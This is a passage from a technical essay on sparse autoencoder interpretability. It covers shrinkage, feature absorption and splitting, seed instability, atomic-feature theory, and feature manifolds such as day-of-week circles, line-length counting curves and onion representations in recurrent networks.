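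Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the strengths that best reconstructed each vector. In ReLU SAEs, these strengths were higher on average than the encoder's. In TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, they were not higher on average, and the corrections were smaller. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ran the same test on a tiny artificial network with known features. The correction raised strengths by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and lowered them by 0.05% in the TopK SAE.

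An average error of 22.5% is large, but it doesn't create gradation if it affects every token equally. When a single latent is active, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from whatever amount is present, so two tokens with equal amounts still get equal strengths. With two active latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of $c$, the loss is smallest when each strength is too low by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1+c)}$$

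Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the true amount is 2. The latent's activation is 1.7 when it is active alone, 1.8 when a second latent at a cosine of 0.5 is also active, and 1.4 when that cosine is −0.5. But cosines between unrelated directions are usually much closer to zero, and at 0.1 the activation differs from 1.7 by only about 0.03.

Shrinkage, like a negative bias, exaggerates the ratio between a strong activation and a weak one, and it can remove the weak one. But it is a poor explanation for a large gap between two tokens with equal amounts of the feature, and it can't explain a gap that also appears in a TopK SAE.

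### Overlap between directions

Interference from other features can raise or lower a latent's reading, and the extreme case is a pair of features with exactly opposite directions. Small networks tend to learn this arrangement when two features have to share one dimension. It works well as long as the two rarely occur together. If they occur together with strengths 2 and 1.5, they partly cancel, and a latent for the first feature reads 0.5 instead of 2.

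Bal shows how this can mislead people about which feature a latent detects. The artificial network had to fit 32 features into 8 dimensions, so it dropped ten and represented the other 22. Bal matched each of the 22 to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring the sign, as evaluations commonly do. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. Bal traces such failures in good SAEs to opposite pairs, since a latent can't have a negative strength. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 failed, mostly because other latents filled the places TopK allows. The same test on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small found a good match for only 7 of 83 concepts. One of those 7 latents failed, but the sample is too small to estimate a failure rate.

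Overlap can also produce a weak activation that looks like partial membership in a category. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a general latent and three more specific latents that seemed to belong under it, because the general latent was active whenever they were. One of the three represented a different concept from the others, and the general latent activated only weakly on it, which the paper calls spurious. Someone who took activation strength as a degree of membership would have called that concept a marginal case.

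The SAE does not seem to be the only source of the gradation, because the model itself stores the features in overlapping directions and its later layers receive the same vectors. The SAE adds an error of its own if a better method could recover the true coefficients from those vectors.

### An encoder that takes one step

When an SAE encoder fails to find the right sparse code for a vector, a better method often could. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the encoder, which computes a single weighted sum for each latent, can't always find the right code even when it is recoverable from the vector. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Their theorem covers any case with more features than dimensions and at least two features active at once. It complements the limits that Garg and colleagues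 proved on how precisely a linear probe can read many features.

Three features in a plane are enough to see why. Give them directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ at 120 degrees to each other, so that $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, and allow at most two to be present at a time. Each pair of directions encloses its own third of the plane, so anyone who knows the directions can work out the coefficients exactly from where the vector lies. Now suppose feature 1 is always present at 1, sometimes alone and sometimes with one of the others:

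| Activation vector | True coefficient of feature 1 | Reading along $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $d_1 + d_3$ | 1 | 0.5 |

No encoder direction $w$ can give the same reading in all three rows and still respond to $d_1$. The readings match only if $w \cdot d_2$ and $w \cdot d_3$ are both zero. But $d_1 = -(d_2 + d_3)$, so $w \cdot d_1$ is then also zero, and the latent gives the same reading for every input. The variation in the last column comes entirely from the encoder.

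O'Neill and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They trained encoders to predict the true coefficients directly. The mean correlation with the true values was about 0.1 higher for a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units than for the standard SAE encoder. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding, the approach that Deng and colleagues had used, reached a correlation over 10% higher than the others did.

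They also trained the methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and had a language model explain 500 latents from each. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and around 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding. This result is encouraging for better encoders, but F1, like other auto-interpretation scores, counts a latent only as on or off, so it doesn't measure whether the activation strengths are more accurate. Sparse coding did no better than the SAE here, although it had been the most accurate method on artificial data. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning.

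### Splitting

A concept that has one latent in a small SAE often has several in a larger one, each covering part of the original's range. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE for the model's earliest layer, the feature "starts with L" had two latents, one for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and one for tokens that begin with a capital "L".

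If a "dogs" latent splits this way, the lower-case latent falls to zero on " Dog" and another latent takes its place, so their total activation may not have changed. A researcher can find such cases by comparing a simple classifier trained on the best latent with one trained on the best two. For the letter L, adding the second latent clearly raised the classifier's F1 score, while for N it made little difference. Splitting is fairly harmless to someone who looks for it, because each new latent has a clear meaning and together they cover the original concept.

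### Absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains and seems to mean what it did before, but it fails to activate in particular cases because a more specific latent now includes part of its direction.

Suppose the model represents "animal" with a direction $a$ and "dog" with a direction $d$, which are perpendicular and have length one. Every dog is an animal, so text about a dog gives the vector $a + d$. If the SAE has one latent for each feature, it activates both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. But it could also have a latent that points along $a + d$. The vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so this merged latent can reconstruct it alone at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is equally accurate and the penalty is lower, but the animal latent stays at zero on text about dogs.

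The animal latent can also be partly active. If the vector is $a + 0.8d$, the merged latent needs a strength of 1.13 to supply 0.8 of "dog". It supplies 0.8 of "animal" at the same time, so the animal latent only has to add the remaining 0.2. The total cost is 1.33, compared with 1.8 for separate latents. The same calculation for other amounts of "dog" gives:

| True "animal" | True "dog" | Merged latent | Animal latent | L1 cost | L1 cost with separate latents |
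|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

The animal latent's strength is one minus the amount of "dog". Someone who saw only this latent would see a smooth gradation and might conclude that dogs are poor examples of animals, although the model has "animal" at 1 in every row. The latent's strength is misleading even though the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction in this example.

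An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern in one step, because an encoder direction of $a - d$ gives 1 minus the amount of "dog". The scheme fails if "dog" is stronger than "animal". On $a + 1.2d$, a merged latent that supplies enough "dog" also supplies 1.2 of "animal", and the animal latent can't go below zero to remove the excess.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever the specific feature never occurs without the general one. They let the specific latent take over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty for a token with both features is $2 - \delta$, so the loss is lowest when absorption is complete. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, but if each has length one, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2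 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

Dropping the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial data with a general feature and a specific one, and it learned the same pattern. One latent in place of two frees a place for something else, which improves the reconstruction. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a penalty on the number of active latents favours the opposite merger, in which specific concepts such as "apple" and "banana" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. With $k$ specific concepts active and differences of size $\alpha$ from the shared direction, this happens when the penalty per latent exceeds

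$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Ignoring the differences between $k$ related concepts increases the error by $\alpha^2 k$ but uses $k-1$ fewer latents, so a single latent is favored when the penalty per latent exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. The strength of the penalty can therefore determine whether a family of related concepts gets one latent or many.

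### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a token, a property they could check without a human judge. They gave the model prompts that listed the first letters of a few words and ended with a request for the first letter of another. They trained a linear probe to recognise each letter from the activation vector at that word, then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

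One of these latents, in layer 3, looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on " short". The model could identify the first letter of " short", and the probe found it in the activation vector. Another latent, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent typically did, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

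Two further tests checked whether the model relied on this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero did. Setting the "short" latent to zero no longer had a significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the probe's direction from it.

They then counted such cases across the Gemma Scope SAEs. A case qualified if the probe classified the letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were at zero, and a single other latent with some of the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They stopped counting at layer 17 of Gemma because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

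This is strong evidence that a general latent can fail on one particular word for reasons unrelated to the concept. It is weaker evidence about graded strengths, because the count includes only cases where the main latents are completely off. Chanin and colleagues describe how to relax that requirement but didn't do so, so their count doesn't show how often a main latent is weakened instead.

### Partial absorption

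They did observe weakened latents in artificial data. In one experiment, a specific feature always had a strength of 1 and occurred only together with a general feature, whose strength varied slightly around 1. In another, the general feature was always at 1, but in 5% of cases the specific feature occurred without it. The general feature's latent gave these readings:

| Experiment | True general feature | True specific feature | General latent |
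|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Varying strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Varying strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Occasional separation | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Occasional separation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the first experiment, the merged latent can't adjust the two features separately, so the general latent adds a small correction. When the true strength drops from 1.00 to 0.90, the reading also drops by 0.10. Differences between two tokens that both have the specific feature can therefore be accurate, but a comparison between a token that has it and one that doesn't is off by 0.78. For example, if the general latent is "dog" and a more specific latent responds to one spelling, comparing that spelling with another is unreliable.

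*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post from the same project, suggests a visible sign of this mixing. It used SAEs with only five latents on data with 20 features, and required each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same, which prevents absorption in simpler cases. Two specific features occurred only together with a third, general one. The latents for the two specific features each took on part of the general feature's direction, along with a negative part of the other specific feature's direction. In plots of how often each activation strength occurred, clean latents had one peak, and each of the two mixed latents had four. A mixed latent fired strongly when its main feature was present and weakly when the general feature occurred without it. The presence or absence of the other specific feature split each of these peaks in two.

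In this data, the weak activations come from a different feature rather than from mild cases of the main one. A variant with overlapping directions (cosines of ±0.05) showed the same mixing with more noise. The researchers could restore clean latents in the original setting by penalising any activation below 70% of a latent's maximum, but they struggled to make this work on SAEs for real language models. They suspect that the peaks there overlap too much to separate, and point out that the highest peak may not belong to the feature a person would want the latent to track. A smooth histogram in a real SAE therefore doesn't prove that the latent is clean.

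The post also found that mixing doesn't require related features. An ordinary SAE with eight latents for four independent features learned a separate latent for two of them occurring together, and the individual latents for those two features turned off when it fired. An SAE with only one latent merged a general feature with its two specific ones. That latent would fire more strongly on texts with a specific feature than on texts with the general feature alone, which is the opposite of absorption.

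### Different seeds, different latents

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting points shows most directly which strengths depend on the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted two latents in different SAEs as a match if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

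The automatic explanations of unstable latents reflect their focus on surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Unstable latents also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

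The unstable latents of one SAE together spanned nearly the same space as those of another, so their instability isn't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but the directions they learned within it varied, and the features there recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

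Which of two word forms has the higher strength can depend on the direction of the SAE's latent. Suppose the model's vectors for the two forms have length one and lie 40 degrees apart in such a plane. An SAE with a latent along the first form gives strengths of 1 and 0.77. If the nearest latent in another SAE lies along the second form, the strengths are 0.77 and 1. The two latents have a cosine of 0.77, so they count as a match. A latent can therefore recur in every SAE with different strengths. Sometimes the strengths recur too, as with the two matching Arabic latents of Bricken and colleagues.

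Delisle and Tan describe how TopK in particular can cause this. If a vector has a component of 10 along one direction, a single latent along that direction with strength 10 reproduces it. Two latents at 60 degrees on either side, each also with strength 10, give the same result, because each contributes 5 along the direction and their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalize strength, so it doesn't favor the single latent over the pair as long as there is room for another active latent. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total strength to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, latents from different seeds became more similar.

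The L1 penalty makes activation strengths too low, but it also makes the latents more reproducible. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 0.3% of latents were unstable in an L1 SAE with about 62 active latents per token, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with 64. The L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 89%. Choosing an SAE to avoid shrinkage can therefore make its latents more dependent on the seed.

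### Atomic features

The main reply to this view is that these failures come from SAEs of the wrong size or sparsity, and that a good enough SAE finds the model's real features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make this argument in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ features with non-negative coefficients. They prove that if the features occur in varied enough combinations, there is only one efficient way to decompose the vectors. Any smaller set of directions that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They call the features in the efficient decomposition atomic.

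Real SAEs are probably too small to hold all of these features. Under the paper's recovery principle, such an SAE still finds the most common ones if it allows a suitable number of active latents and its error is close to the best possible. The guarantee covers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the SAE's size. A larger SAE should add rarer features and keep the common ones.

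Three predictions follow. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share latents for features that are common in both datasets. And large enough SAEs should have latents for both general and specific features, so a general latent that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the decoder directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in the SAEs of all five larger sizes. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched. The corresponding figures for principal components had a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Recovery of hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species was best at one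 of the two largest sizes.

The letter prefixes also showed a general latent disappearing and returning. For the best latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini model, the table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which it fired:

| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

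In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases, each with part of the "starts with a" direction mixed in. Chanin and colleagues had found the same thing in Gemma. The dip went away when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest one, so the limit on active latents may matter more than the size of the SAE.

These results are good evidence that SAEs can find real and stable directions, and they count against the idea that absorption is unavoidable. They don't yet show whether the same holds for language models. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption as width grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. This could mean that those SAEs are still in the middle range or allow too few active latents, but nobody knows how large they would have to be. The tests also used embedding models, which produce one vector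 for a whole text, so they involve no separate strengths for " dog" and " Dog" within a sentence. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

A match between two latents also doesn't show that their strengths are right. Matching by direction uses the same cosine threshold of 0.7 as the seed study, so matched latents could still rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Matching by activation is more relevant to a graded reading, and 60% to 66% of the smaller SAE's latents recurred by that measure. But the required correlation was only 0.7, which can leave about half the variance in one latent's strength unexplained by the other's.

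For general and specific features, the theory doesn't promise correct strengths at all. The guarantee there concerns when a latent fires, and Peng and colleagues show that strengths can change without affecting this. With $z_a$ and $z_d$ for the true amounts of "animal" and "dog", and any $\mu$ of zero or more,

$$z_a\, a + z_d\, d = (z_a + \mu z_d)\, a + z_d\, (d - \mu a)$$

Both sides describe the same vector with the same two latents active. For $a + 0.8d$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the animal latent reads 1.4 instead of 1, whereas under absorption it read 0.2. Absorption corresponds to negative values of $\mu$, which the theory excludes by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, as in $a + 1.2d$. A general latent may read too high on its specific cases, but it can read too low only where that assumption fails. A feature for one spelling of a word counts as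 a specific feature here if the model also has a feature for the word itself, because the spelling never occurs without the word.

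## The view that concepts need more than one direction with one intensity

In the explanations so far, each concept has one direction. If "dog" has a direction, every token has a correct amount of "dog", even when an SAE measures it wrongly. Some concepts, such as the day of the week, don't fit this picture well. The day takes seven values in a repeating order, and it's hard to say what a single amount of it would measure. A model could represent such a concept with a combination of several directions, or give different meanings to different lengths along one direction. A latent's graded strengths could then be neither degrees of a concept nor errors of the SAE.

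### Irreducible features

Listing the values of two unrelated features side by side produces a two-dimensional feature, so a useful definition has to exclude such pairs. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) do this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by defining when a feature is irreducible. They define a feature as a function that gives each text in some set a list of numbers. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of those numbers splits the list into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible because they are roughly independent, and dog breed would be reducible because each breed can have its own direction, with only one active at a time.

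A circle is irreducible. If a point on it has the coordinates (cos φ, sin φ), knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Both coordinates are also nonzero at almost every point, rather than only one at a time.

Real activation vectors rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how closely a candidate meets them. To find candidates, they group SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuild the activation vectors from one group at a time. The directions of two latents are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both latents would have to be active for most points on the circle, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE should instead learn many latents in that plane, each active for a few neighbouring values.

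In GPT-2 Small, the rebuilt vectors formed circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by irreducibility, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They could interpret few of the other groups, and they don't know whether models have few such features or whether the method misses most of them.

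### What a strength means on a circle

Suppose a latent points at angle $\varphi_i$ in the plane of the circle, and a token's vector has radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$. The pre-activation is then

$$p_i = r\cos(\varphi - \varphi_i) + b_i$$

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. With a bias of zero and every radius equal to one, a latent that points at Tuesday has a strength of 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and zero on the other four days. The strength measures how close each day is to Tuesday on the circle. A strength of 0.62 on Wednesday doesn't mean that Wednesday is 62% Tuesday or that the model is 62% confident that it is Tuesday.

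The Tuesday latent's strength also depends on the radius. A Wednesday with a radius of 1.6 gives it a strength of 1, the same as an ordinary Tuesday. A second latent, pointing at Wednesday, distinguishes the two cases because it has a strength of 0.62 on the ordinary Tuesday and 1.6 on the strong Wednesday. Together, the two latents determine both the day, from the ratio of their strengths, and the intensity, from their common scale.

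The circles that Engels and colleagues found have something like an intensity. In most of the groups, the direction of greatest variation was the radius of the circle, so they suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone. The model may therefore represent how strongly a token expresses any day of the week, but measuring that strength requires the whole group of latents.

### Does the model use the circle?

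Engels and colleagues tested this with calendar arithmetic, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite having the circles, so a clear geometric shape does not guarantee that a model can use it.

In the two larger models, they then moved the vector at the day's token to another day's position on the circle, and set everything else in the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day, so the circle carries most of the information the model uses from that token.

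The same intervention also worked with the plane derived from the SAE latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, this plane was slightly less effective than one Engels and colleagues fitted directly to that layer. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This suggests that the latents as a group capture something the model uses, even though the strength of any one latent is easy to misread.

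Engels and colleagues also tested points off the circle, varying the angle and changing the radius from zero to twice its normal value. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

It is still unclear whether the circle is one continuous feature or seven separate ones that happen to form a ring. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah suggests looking at intermediate cases. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of continuity. Mistral shows this pattern in a late layer, where "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday.

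### Counting characters in a line

Days and months are single words, so someone who favours the token view could still say that the latents respond to particular tokens. A count of characters is a better test, because it isn't written in any token. Many documents break lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model has to track the current line's length, even though token numbers don't indicate length.

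In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They took their latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

Ten latents rose and fell smoothly with the number of characters since the last break. One seemed to be active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges overlapped, so two latents were active for most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

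Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a curve that resembles a helix, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the vectors from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve. The curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface of related directions that together represent one varying quantity. Each latent covers one stretch of the curve and activates most strongly near the middle of that stretch.

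A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to read such latents. Each has strength 1 at its own count and falls evenly to zero ten characters away:

| Characters in the line | Latent for 40 | Latent for 50 | Latent for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 47 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 53 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 57 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The middle latent has a strength of 0.7 at both 47 and 53 characters, so only the strengths of neighbouring latents distinguish the two counts. Its strength increases as the count approaches 50 from either side. A test for a rising relationship would miss this completely. If a latent's strength peaks in the middle of the range and falls off evenly on both sides, and all counts are equally common, its correlation with the count is zero, even though the count alone determines the strength.

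In this example, halving the strengths of all three latents leaves the position on the curve unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the length of the vector within the curve's six dimensions reflects the model's confidence in its count. The evidence reading could therefore be right about the latents as a group even though it is wrong about each one.

Two interventions support the claim that the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve hurt predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average vector for that count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

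### Why one direction isn't enough for a count

A linear probe on Haiku's activation vectors predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1, but either a single direction or a curve can produce such a good fit. For example, height on a spiral staircase rises steadily with the step number, so height alone predicts the step even though the steps lie on a spiral. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional probes of this kind and made little progress until they looked at the latents.

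They give two reasons why a single direction would work badly for the model. The first is that it would give poor resolution for large counts. If all 150 counts lie along one ray with equal spacing, the vector for 150 must be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation then squeezes the large counts together. Suppose each character adds 1 along the ray, and the rest of the activation vector is perpendicular to the ray and has length 10. The vectors for 1 and 2 characters then differ in angle by 5.6 degrees, but those for 149 and 150 differ by less than 0.03 degrees. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

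The other reason for using more than one direction is that it helps the model compare quantities. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the units within an attention block) that rotate the curve for one quantity relative to the curve for the other, so that the two match best when the count is a little below the width. If each quantity were a single number, the same operation would multiply them, and the product would rise steadily with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

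These reasons apply to quantities with many values that the model must distinguish. They are much weaker for a concept like "dog", which might need only a few levels.

### Counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download, using public SAEs. Latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same hill-shaped response. One in Llama peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69. The peaks of the 20 latents that varied most with the count covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149.

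Probes predicted the count less well than in Haiku and worked best in somewhat later layers. The best $R^2$ was 0.79 in Llama and 0.87 in Gemma. GPT-2 reached only 0.36, and its latents were less cleanly tuned. Its line-break accuracy was also below 20% at every model size, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B. T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, so these results show that the pattern exists but not that the models rely on it.

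Automatic labels often missed what these latents do. Gurnee and colleagues had the same trouble when they read examples themselves: they saw dozens of latents that were vaguely about line breaks, and could tell them apart only on text whose width they had controlled. Two latents with the label "line breaks" and different strengths could be encoding different counts.

### How SAEs divide a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways an SAE can represent a curve, and a latent's strength means something different in each. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active on the whole curve, and their strengths vary smoothly, like coordinates on a map. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve with little overlap, so most of the information is in which latent is active. In dilution, which lies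 between these, many redundant latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the curve.

In artificial data with known curves, the SAE captured the curves best when it could use about four latents at once. With fewer, it split a curve across unrelated groups, and with many more, it diluted the curve. The same vectors can therefore produce activation strengths that mean different things under different SAE settings.

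Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. On average, the latents diluted the curves that represent these concepts. Adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies.

The latents for years show that simple labels can mislead. Most of the SAEs learned some latents that track the last digit, and so repeat every ten years, and others that track the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 might be as strong on 1977 as on 1987 but weaker on 1986. Its strength would then measure closeness in the last digit rather than in time.

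It is unclear how much of a model works this way. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents are independent, while a small fraction form clusters that fire together more often than chance. This suggests groups are uncommon. But latents that split a curve into pieces rarely fire together, so counting co-occurrences would miss them. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions can miss groups too. Bhalla and colleagues found that it failed to recover the groups for days, colours and temperatures, while statistics on which latents fire together did much better. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents by direction, found so few interpretable shapes.

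### Onion representations

On a circle or a curve, different directions have different meanings. A network could also use different lengths along one direction to represent different meanings. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found such a code in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and stores everything it remembers in a single vector, called its state. The researchers trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order.

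The smallest networks gave each token one direction and marked its position by length. With invented scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first three positions, the sequence "b d a" would be

$$h = 1\,e_b + 0.1\,e_d + 0.01\,e_a$$

where $e_b$ is the direction for "b". The longest component determines the first output, "b". The network then receives "b" as its next input and removes that component, which leaves "d" as the longest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

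Each decimal digit in the strength of "b" now shows whether "b" occurs at a particular position. A strength of 0.1 means that "b" is in the second position, and 1.01 means that it is in the first and third. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 moves "b" to the front rather than producing more of it.

Csordás and colleagues tested this by editing the state so that one stored token would change and the rest would stay the same. They compared three kinds of edit, each based on a different idea of how the network stores the sequence:

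| Size of the state | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | One direction per token, scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled edit worked. When the researchers fixed the scaling terms instead of learning them, accuracy fell to 21%. Probes, including nonlinear ones, also failed to read the whole sequence from the state at once, while a probe that removed the tokens one by one was almost perfect.

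Small networks probably use the onion code because they lack room for separate directions. A separate direction for each of 30 possible tokens at each of nine positions would require 270 directions in a state of only 64 numbers, while the onion code needs 30. Larger networks have enough room and do use separate directions. The scaled edit works on them too, so its success doesn't prove that a network relies on length alone.

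Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models are under similar pressure because they fit a great many features into a comparatively small vector, though they didn't test this. The code also only allows a sequence to be read in order, forwards or backwards, so it is less useful for most of what a language model does.

### Order in a toy transformer

A model has to represent how concepts relate as well as which ones are present. Adding the directions for "Alice", "France", "Bob" and "Thailand" gives the same vector whether Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand or the reverse. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that researchers need to find feature vectors and also understand how models combine them.

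*Order by Scale* describes one solution in a small transformer that has attention blocks but no feedforward blocks. To store two tokens in order, the model adds their vectors with different weights:

$$h = \alpha\, a + \beta\, b$$

For example, the vector $0.7a + 0.3b$ might represent the order "a b", and $0.3a + 0.7b$ would then represent "b a". Unlike in the onion code, the absolute lengths don't matter, so doubling both weights doesn't change the order.

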